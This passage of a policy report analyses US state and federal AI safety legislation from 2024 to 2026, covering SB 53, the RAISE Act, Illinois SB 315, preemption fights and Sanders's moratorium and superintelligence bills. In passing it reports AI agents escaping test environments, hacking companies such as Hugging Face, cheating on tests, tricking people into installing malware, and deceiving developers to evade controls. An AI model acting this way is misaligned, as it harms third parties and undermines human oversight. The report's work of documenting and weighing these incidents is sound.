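That argument is right about much of the rhetoric, but the fiercest claims fit the earlier drafts better than the final bill. The coalition letter and the chamber's complaint about training both attacked the exemption that the committee removed in June. The final bill was much milder, won support that the earlier drafts had lacked, above all from Anthropic, and passed both houses comfortably. Nobody proposed a ban in California that year, so we can't know how much harder the companies would have fought one, but it seems very unlikely that 49 members of the Assembly would have voted for it. Newsom's later conduct is further evidence that moderation matters. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a lighter bill by Wiener (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading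 artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

### The coalition and the expert report

On a more hopeful reading, the campaign prepared the way for later laws. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener said that the debate had "dramatically advanced the issue of AI safety" and forced the big laboratories to be specific about the protections they could offer. Calvin said that the bill had inspired a national movement. Politicians and campaigners usually make such claims after a defeat, but the coalition behind this bill was unusually broad. It included the service employees' union SEIU, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and more than 180 artists, most of them from Hollywood. Few of these supporters had been involved in debates about catastrophic risk from AI.

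There is better evidence that SB 1047 led to the expert report. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he would work with Li and other experts on rules for AI, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) confirms that he convened a working group on frontier models after the veto. SB 53 then put the group's recommendations into law, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Without SB 1047, Newsom would have had much less reason to commission an alternative.

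The alternative, SB 53, came from the governor who had vetoed SB 1047, with help from one of the bill's best-known critics, and it kept only part of what the coalition had fought for. It required developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protected whistleblowers. It did not revive SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down or its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, the two provisions closest to what PauseAI US wanted.

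## Transparency and audit laws in California, New York and Illinois, 2025–2026

New York and Illinois followed California within a year of SB 53. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. SB 315 goes further than the other two laws by requiring a yearly outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in its briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the three laws a de facto national standard because developers will offer their most advanced models in all three states.

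### What the laws have in common

All three laws apply to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a general model. The heavier duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), gives large developers four main duties, which New York and Illinois copied almost word for word:

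1. Publish a safety plan, which the laws call a frontier AI framework, and comply with it. The plan must describe how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it reviews the risks before it releases a model or uses it extensively itself.
2. Publish a report with each new model, summarising the risk assessments and their results and stating how far outside testers took part.
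3. Send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models.
4. Report critical safety incidents.

Under these laws, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The laws require developers to write about loss of control, which pause groups fear most.

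California's SB 53 imposes a narrow duty to report incidents. A developer must report stolen weights or a loss of control only if the incident leads to death or injury. It must also report a model that deceives it to get round its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and indicates a materially higher catastrophic risk. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's experimental model hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Unless someone was hurt or the losses were enormous, the law would have required OpenAI to report the hack only if the model had deceived the company in this way.

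An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required developers to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights, and to explain their reasoning if they released a model that posed a catastrophic risk, according to a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (*SB 53*, 2025). By September, the bill no longer included either requirement.

### How the three laws differ

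The table compares California's SB 53 with New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | More than 10^26 training operations and $500m annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for safety plans and audits |
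| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation |
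| Power to stop a release because of its risk | None | None | None |

In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it files a disclosure statement and pays a share of the regulator's costs. This rule resembles licensing, but the statement mainly covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and neither law lets officials refuse it because a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. A later legislature could turn the rule into a licensing requirement by adding a safety condition, but neither state has done so.

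### One developer under all three laws

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a frontier model and wants to release it in March 2028, when all three laws will apply in full. Its testers find that the model can give expert help with making a dangerous virus, and that the safeguards fail to block such requests once in fifty attempts. In its published plan, the company says it will not release a model with this ability until the safeguards fail less than once in a thousand attempts.

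By this point, the company will have filed its statements in New York and Illinois and published its plan. None of the three states had to approve the training run. If the testers' assessment covers the company's own use of the model, a summary will go to all three states, possibly weeks later. The officials who read it can't order the company to do anything about the risk.

If the company releases the model anyway, it will break its own plan. It must also publish a summary of the test results, so it can't simply hide the failure rate. For a first violation, each state's attorney general could seek at most $1 million, for a total of $3 million, which the company earns in about thirteen hours. The states might count several violations, but the total would have to be much larger to outweigh the profits from a leading model.

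The company could avoid violating its plan by changing it first. It could raise its permitted failure rate to one in twenty, release the model, and publish the new plan with a justification within 30 days of the change. The attorney general could sue if the justification was misleading, but an honest statement that the company had decided to accept more risk would satisfy the law, though it might embarrass the company.

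California and Illinois prohibit developers from punishing an employee for warning the authorities if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that releasing a model poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. This protection covers only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team would have to rely on general whistleblower law. California removed contractors from its bill, which left out many of the outside specialists whom developers hire to test models. New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

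The Illinois audit is annual, so it would probably take place after the release. If the company had broken its plan, the auditor would describe the breach in a report, and the company would have to publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. The law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the model was safe enough to release, and if the company had loosened its plan instead of breaking it, the auditor might well find that it had complied.

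If someone then used the model to make the virus and 60 people became seriously ill, the company would have to report the incident within 72 hours in New York and Illinois and within 15 days in California. It would also have to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it found that more lives were in imminent danger. None of the three laws would require it to withdraw the model. An attorney general who wanted to force a withdrawal would have to use other law, as Florida is trying to do against OpenAI. All three statutes leave such remedies in place.

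A company with the same model but only $400 million in revenue would have far fewer duties. It would publish a short description of the model, including its languages and intended uses, and report critical incidents, but only large developers can be fined for failing to report. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, made a similar complaint about SB 53, arguing that small companies can build risky models too and citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

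### How New York lost its bar on dangerous releases

The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, could have stopped the company in this example. That version, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, and fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

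That bill counted using a model inside the company as deployment, unless the use was for training, evaluation or legal compliance. It would therefore have barred a developer from using a dangerous model for its own work while keeping it from the public. The bill also covered some smaller models trained on the outputs of a frontier model, if their own training cost more than $5 million. The amended act dropped that category, so it covers a distilled model only if that model itself passes the 10^26 threshold.

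Under the bar on release, developers could still have trained larger models without permission and released them if the risk was reasonable, so it would not have amounted to a halt. The state would also have found it hard to enforce the bar in time. Developers had to keep records of their tests but did not have to send them to the attorney general before release, so the state might have learned of the danger only from an employee. A judge would then have had to decide whether safeguards that failed once in fifty attempts left an unreasonable risk. Even so, no other provision in the three states' bills came as close to what pause groups want. In a July comparison of state bills, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted the bar as a feature of RAISE and described SB 53 in terms of transparency and whistleblower protection.

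State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, the sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, hoped that SB 53 would help their bill. On the day Newsom signed SB 53, they urged New York to act as well in *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible* (2025), presenting the two measures as doing the same simple thing. But the comparison also gave Hochul an alternative to their text. In December she sent back a draft that replaced the RAISE Act with language almost identical to SB 53, according to people who had seen it and spoke to Axios (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025).

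Hochul signed the original bill later that month, after the legislature had agreed to change it. In her accompanying memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had a point about the phrase "unreasonable risk", since no court had applied it to a frontier model. But lawmakers could have defined the phrase or named particular dangerous abilities. Instead, the amendments of 27 March 2026 repealed the whole text and removed the bar, the injunctions and the larger fines. The bar had been law for about three months. All that remains of it is a sentence in the act's introductory findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

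New York's new act does add confidential summaries of internal risks and a dedicated regulator, both missing from the earlier text. The regulator is an office in the Department of Financial Services, which developers will pay for, and it can write rules and ask for more information after an incident. The office could probably make the law more demanding without new legislation, but its stated powers concern reporting and publication, so it probably could not restore a ban on release by itself.

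### Where the pause groups stood

The best record of who supported SB 53 is the list in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis. The list has more than fifty names, including FLI and the Existential Risk Observatory, the group behind the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, but not PauseAI, PauseAI US, ControlAI, MIRI or Stop AI.

FLI supported a law that was much weaker than the pre-release certification it had asked for in 2023. It may even have meant to support an earlier, stronger version of the bill. The committee warned that some organisations might not have had time to reconsider their positions after the latest amendments, which removed the audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

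The missing names are weak evidence, because PauseAI US was also absent from the committee's June 2024 list for SB 1047, a bill it later campaigned for. There appears to be no record of PauseAI US making a similar appeal for SB 53 or criticizing it. The group might have lost interest in a bill so much weaker than SB 1047, or had too few people to campaign for it. It did defend state laws in general when it campaigned against federal preemption.

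There is less evidence about the other two laws, RAISE and SB 315. PauseAI, PauseAI US, ControlAI, MIRI and Stop AI appear not to have publicly endorsed or criticized either one. The texts of the laws name no supporters, so they don't show whether FLI or anyone else lobbied for them. The groups' silence is most surprising on RAISE, because Hochul's amendments removed the provision that a group seeking a halt had the most reason to defend.

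### What the laws can achieve

Supporters of a halt can fairly object that these laws leave the important decisions to developers, who choose which risks to measure, how much risk to accept and which safeguards to use. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' disclosures, and called its enforcement much more lenient than SB 1047's. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* called SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

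The laws may also discourage precise promises, because a company that commits to a failure rate below one in a thousand can be fined for missing it. It is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards. New York's requirement that companies describe their plans in detail may help if the new office enforces it.

California and New York do not require independent checks of what developers report. False statements are illegal, but an official who suspects one will usually have to rely on the developer's documents or on someone inside the company. Anthropic wrote in its letter supporting SB 53 that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Critics can therefore also argue that making those practices compulsory would not fix them if they were inadequate, although there would be less reason for a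 halt if they were adequate.

Anthropic's own answer was that developers might abandon these practices without a law, because companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing pressure to cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. This is a sensible but limited reason to support SB 53. The law prevents a developer from dropping its safety plan altogether or weakening it in secret, but the developer can still weaken the plan openly.

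Other supporters regard disclosure as a first step. Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, published the *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025), which asked only for "basic transparency measures" so that AI would not catch the public off guard, as social media had. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, California chose to build the evidence for future regulation "without freezing a technology" of great economic and scientific value. Pause groups could use the same evidence to argue for a freeze, but this defence of the law assumes there will be time to collect it.

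There is little evidence so far for judging these laws. California's first annual reports on incidents and whistleblowers are due in January 2027, New York's first incident report in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. California's reports will be anonymous and combine figures from several companies, so campaigners may learn that incidents occurred without learning which developer was responsible. Published safety plans and model reports are more useful to outsiders because they name the company and can be compared from year to year.

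Illinois's audit requirement is the best evidence that a weak law can lead to a stronger one. In July 2025, California's lawmakers planned to require audits from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, but by September they had dropped the idea. Illinois will require audits from 2028. Developers may satisfy its law by following a federal standard instead, but only if that standard also requires independent audits. This gives Illinois some influence over the content of any future federal standard.

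The audit shares a weakness with the laws it builds on, since companies are held to standards they set themselves. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditors check whether companies have complied with their own standards. Illinois forbids the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. But the company still chooses its auditor each year, so a strict one may lose business. However, auditors will see unredacted documents and must assess whether internal controls work, so they should find some failures that nobody outside the company would otherwise know about.

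OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's SB 315, the Daily Herald reported. OpenAI had opposed California's SB 1047. In August 2025, it asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Critics can say that OpenAI would not have backed the Illinois law if the law could seriously restrict its work. Defenders can reply that within a year, a leading developer went from asking for substitutes for state rules to supporting a stricter state law.

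OpenAI seems to have accepted the audit because it knew an auditor could expose a broken promise but couldn't stop a model's release. Its support suggests that lawmakers can win more inspection without a hard fight, but not that they could win the power to block a release. At the signing, Representative Daniel Didech, one of the bill's sponsors, presented the law as a middle course, saying that governments had answered earlier technologies "not by banning the technology and not by taking a hands-off approach", but with safeguards.

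### What the sponsors asked for next

Less than two months later, Didech signed a statement that went well beyond safeguards. He published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) on 3 September 2026 with the other lead sponsors of the three laws: Bores, Gounardes, Scott Wiener of California and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois. The statement cited reports of AI agents cheating on tests, hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software.

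The five legislators asked the frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The companies would negotiate it together, and third parties would verify compliance. The framework would slow AI development until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race to build more capable systems. The legislators wrote that such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

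Their request is close to a conditional pause, much closer than anything in the laws the five had passed. It also implies that they didn't expect those laws to be enough. But it has no legal force, and they did not specify how much slower development should be, how anyone would measure progress on safety, or what would happen to a company that refused. They also did not address antitrust law, which can make it risky for competitors to agree to limit what they produce.

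Bores and colleagues added that the framework should not replace action by states, the federal government or international bodies. They turned to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. None of them promised a bill that would require a slowdown.

The statement is good evidence that legislators who pass a transparency law don't necessarily consider the matter settled. It is weaker evidence that the laws themselves changed the sponsors' minds, because the sponsors cited the summer's incidents and did not mention learning anything from a safety plan, a confidential report or a whistleblower. Two of the three laws had not yet taken effect.

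## Congress and the states, 2025–2026: preemption, data centres and a bill to ban superintelligence

In May 2025, while legislators in California and New York were working on their transparency laws, a US House committee added a clause to the year's main budget bill that would have banned state and local regulation of AI for ten years. The Senate removed the clause, but the Trump administration and members of Congress have since looked for other ways to preempt, or override, state AI laws. PauseAI US has campaigned against preemption, although its main demand is a treaty. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed two federal bills that go much further than any state law. One would halt the construction of data centres, and the other would ban superintelligence.

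### How a federal law displaces a state law

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can decide how far the override goes. It can set a minimum standard that states may exceed, or it can bar states from adding requirements of their own. Congress can also forbid state rules without writing any federal ones, as the ten-year ban would have done.

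California gives developers 15 days to make most reports of serious incidents, while Illinois will allow 72 hours and require a yearly audit. If Congress set a ten-day deadline and required no audits, the effect would depend on whether states could keep stricter rules. If they could, making the federal law a floor, the ten-day deadline would replace California's and Illinois would keep both its audit and its 72-hour deadline. If the federal law were a ceiling, Illinois would lose both. The country would gain very little in return, because the largest developers would have had to report to the states anyway.

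Preemption proposals often exempt "generally applicable" laws. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* explains that these are laws that do not single out AI, so a court would probably not exempt California's SB 53. Beyond that, it finds little certainty about which laws would qualify. Florida's suit against OpenAI would have a much better chance of surviving because it relies on consumer protection and product liability law, which applies to any business. A preemption law with this exemption could therefore still let people sue after they are hurt, while removing the state laws that make developers disclose dangers beforehand.

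### The ten-year ban of 2025

The House clause included no federal rules to replace the state ones. One online appeal asked Americans to phone and email both their senators, then the members of the Senate Budget Committee and the party leaders, and to keep calling daily until the clause was removed. It conceded that stopping the states might be acceptable if Congress could be trusted to regulate AI properly. But Congress had shown little interest in doing so, and the result could be a decade without any rules.

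The appeal's sample phone script also asked senators to object to the ban under the Byrd Rule. The Senate can pass a budget bill of this kind by a simple majority, but the rule lets senators object to provisions that have nothing to do with the budget. One reader replied that even the ban's supporters knew about the rule, and that callers would do better to explain what was wrong with the ban. The reader thought this might work with conservatives too, since many of them care about states' rights.

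The appeal contains no organisation's name and no request for a pause, so it is weak evidence of what any pause group did. PauseAI US's own report of 500 calls against preemption is better evidence.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. Senators who had supported the ban also voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail, so the margin makes it almost impossible to measure what any campaign contributed. The vote showed that a ban with no federal rules behind it had little support in the Senate, but left open whether senators would accept preemption as part of a federal law on AI.

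### Preemption without Congress

President Trump then tried to restrain the states without a new law. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

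An executive order is an instruction to federal officials and cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this argument within days of the signing. But the federal government can sue a state, and a legislature that depends on federal money may decide that its AI law is not worth risking that money.

Colorado weakened its AI law before any court had ruled on it. The 2024 AI Act mainly covered AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI had challenged it in court. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mostly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The suits may not have been the main reason for the change, since Colorado's legislators had already amended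 the act once. Still, the administration might be able to weaken state laws by challenging them in court, even without winning a case.

On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. As of late November, according to Broadband Breakfast, neither the task force nor the commission's theory had led to a court ruling.

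### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a more ambitious draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that it would have stopped states for three years from enforcing laws on AI development. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

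Those audits would have been twice as frequent as the ones Illinois mandated a month later. The draft may also have gone beyond the state laws by defining "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists among the draft's defined terms. The state laws let developers decide what level is acceptable, so a federal definition could have given auditors an outside standard to apply.

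House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The three-year freeze on state laws was also long for this field. Three years before the draft, GPT-4 was the best model available and no state had a law on frontier models.

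The two representatives' current bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), has a narrower preemption clause. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" regarding transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, protect minors, regulate the companies and people who use AI, and set conditions for their own purchases.

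The laws in California, New York and Illinois cover almost exactly those three areas, but a ban on releasing a dangerous model does not obviously fall under any of the three. If Congress passed the clause with that wording, New York might be unable to strengthen its reporting rules but might still be free to restore the ban on dangerous releases that Governor Hochul removed. A court could decide otherwise, for instance if it found that the ban conflicted with another part of the federal act.

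Trahan's summary of 19 November 2026 changed the outlook for state laws by calling for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal act would stand. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether a state law is more protective. This is difficult when a law is stricter in one respect and looser in another. If a federal act required two audits a year and allowed ten days for incident reports, Illinois's single audit would be weaker and its 72-hour deadline stronger. A judge who compared the laws rule by rule would keep the deadline, but one who compared them as a whole might strike down both rules.

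### Why supporters of a national halt defend the states

AI pause groups want one rule for the whole country, or the whole world, and a national halt would itself override weaker state laws. They object to preemption that removes state laws before Congress has replaced them with anything as strong.

California gives pause groups a particular reason to oppose federal preemption, since PauseAI has named it as a state that could pause AI development alone. A federal ban on state rules for AI development would prevent that, along with every smaller measure California might adopt. Even groups that want a treaty would find a state's power to act useful if treaty talks failed.

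State laws also give companies a reason to negotiate in Washington. A company subject to several different state laws may accept a fairly demanding federal law if it replaces them. If Congress preempts state laws without requiring anything in return, the company has much less reason to accept any federal rules.

The best argument for trading state powers for a federal law is that only the federal government can control exports, negotiate with China, and use classified intelligence to test whether a model would help someone build a weapon. A lasting halt would need all three. A campaigner might therefore accept preemption in exchange for a federal regulator with the power to block a model's release.

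A federal transparency law with a ceiling would be a much worse trade, and could be worse than no federal law. It would add little to the protection from the three existing state laws, and would stop any state from going further, as Illinois did with audits. Congress could strengthen the federal law later, but it has not yet passed a law on frontier AI, while three states have done so in less than a year and a half.

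### The data centre moratorium bill

Sanders' first bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would prohibit anyone from starting or continuing to build or upgrade an AI data centre. Sanders introduced it on 25 March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version on 24 June, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

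The bill covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers any site with a capacity above 20 megawatts that either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or has liquid cooling. These features are typical of AI computing, so the second test would cover most sites whose owners denied that they were meant for AI.

The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws to ensure that:

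1. The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they do not threaten workers, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
2. Workers share in the economic gains from AI, and the government has policies to prevent AI from displacing them.
3. New data centres do not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and do provide union jobs.
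4. Communities can approve or reject data centres that would affect them.

The new legislation would also have to end the moratorium expressly. These conditions are what the sponsors want in exchange for letting construction resume, but a later Congress could repeal the moratorium by an ordinary law without meeting any of them.

The first condition amounts to licensing at release. It has no computation threshold and applies to "artificial intelligence products" in general, so Congress would have to decide whether the government should review every small company's chatbot. PauseAI's licensing proposal would require approval earlier, before large training runs.

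The bill would also prohibit exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres or other large-scale AI work to any country without comparable laws. This would stop American companies from building their data centres abroad instead. Hardly any country has laws that cover AI safety, jobs, electricity prices and union labour together, so the prohibition as drafted would also affect allies and come close to a worldwide ban on exporting this hardware for AI.

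The moratorium would still allow companies to train more powerful models. Existing data centres could keep running, and a company that could perform 10^26 training operations in three months on its existing computers could perform four times as many in a year. It could also move chips from serving customers to training, or use more efficient methods. The moratorium would limit companies more over time, as they ran out of computing power to reassign. Its effect would also depend heavily on what counts as "upgrading", which the bill does not define. The bill counts server racks and equipment as part of a data centre, so installing newer chips in old racks could well be illegal.

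*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) presents the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". The bill's findings quote the Future of Life Institute's appeals of 2023 and 2025. But the announcement does not list the institute or any other pause group as a supporter, and there is no good evidence that any of them endorsed or opposed the bill.

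Pause groups had reasons to be cautious about the bill. It would make the end of its data centre moratorium depend on energy, labour and tax policy, as well as on safety. A group that lobbies both parties would find it hard to defend a requirement for union jobs to Republicans, and PauseAI prefers to build support around a single demand. But data centres attract far more local opposition than training runs do. Sanders' office counted more than 100 communities that had imposed moratoriums and 12 states considering one. These communities are potential allies for pause groups, although many might be satisfied with cheaper electricity.

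The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said a moratorium would limit internet capacity, raise costs and eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. On the day of the announcement, WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber.

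### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their second and stricter bill on 3 September 2026 and released its text on 23 September. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The sponsors cited several incidents that summer in which AI agents left their test environments and broke into other companies' systems. Those incidents seem to have changed how Sanders argued for a pause. In March he mostly argued that it would protect workers and communities from the industry, but by September his main argument was that the companies were losing control of their systems.

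The sponsors also presented the bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards, and says none of the three has taken meaningful steps to act on them.

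The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would also pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The EU's heavier duties begin at the same threshold, which is a tenth of the one in the American state laws. The pause would start immediately, forbidding the next more powerful model on the day the bill took effect, so by that measure the bill is a halt, with intermediate measures to follow.

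A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts, would then write rules. The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had clear rules in place. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

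The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and use. It would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what Sen. Bernie Sanders's office calls the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the government dissolves the company. That penalty is far harsher than the fines in the state laws.

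### Halt first, licences afterwards

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which PauseAI US endorsed, would start with compulsory testing and have officials consider whether licensing should follow. Sanders and Casar would instead start with a halt and lift it through licensing.

The order determines who benefits from delay. If the new department took two years to hire its staff and write its rules, a licensing law alone would let developers spend that time training larger models without permission. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, nobody in the United States could develop a system above the threshold during those two years. Companies that now have good reason to obstruct a regulator would therefore want this one to start work as soon as possible.

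They would also want its rules to be lenient, and the bill's conditions for ending the pause would allow that. The conditions require the department to be ready to supervise advanced AI, but they don't require anyone to show that advanced AI is safe. A president who disliked the pause could fill the posts quickly and approve weak rules within months. A Congress that wanted to prolong the pause could refuse to pay for enough staff. PauseAI's proposal would allow training only if safety is guaranteed, a condition that is much harder to satisfy by political means.

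### Does the ban cover models that already exist?

The sponsors' first published definition of superintelligence covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some people would say that such systems already exist. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president said it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. Under that definition, the bill could have permanently banned a system that only matches human performance, which most researchers would not call superintelligence.

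Stan describes a narrower version, which covers systems that outperform humans in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The department would still have to decide which tasks count and which humans to compare the systems with. A model could easily do better than an average adult at most office tasks but worse than specialists at each of them.

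The bill also deals with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive people, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to modify the system's own functions. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with these traits, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign. Current models already deceive people at times, so a ban might make some models now on sale illegal until their developers removed the traits. Officials could allow those models to stay in use under supervision if the traits are only warning signs.

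### Who supported the bill, and who objected

The named supporters were individuals, several of whom worked at leading AI companies. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and a Google DeepMind engineer. The engineer thought an "existential catastrophe for humanity" was the most likely outcome of the present course.

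None of PauseAI, PauseAI US, ControlAI, MIRI, Stop AI or the Future of Life Institute appears to have publicly endorsed the bill. It comes closer to their main demand than any other bill in Congress, but it does not quite match what most of them ask for. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute would let development resume if certain conditions were met, while the bill's ban on superintelligence is permanent. Its pause on other advanced systems, however, could end before anyone had solved the safety problem. The bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements, but the American pause would not depend on them, and PauseAI's leaders have rejected a unilateral pause.

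Of the organisations worried about advanced AI, the Alliance for Secure AI came closest to publicly refusing to support the bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit for pushing Congress to act, but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Earlier that month, he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and President Xi Jinping.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank, argued that the ban would give China a strategic advantage without removing the risks. This is a serious objection to both the permanent ban and the pause, because a superintelligence built in China could be just as dangerous to Americans. Casar said that some people in the industry also opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The sponsors can answer that the United States is ahead, so a limited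 pause need not give up its lead, though this answer becomes weaker the longer the pause lasts. They can also answer that the United States could hardly persuade China to stop while American companies carried on.

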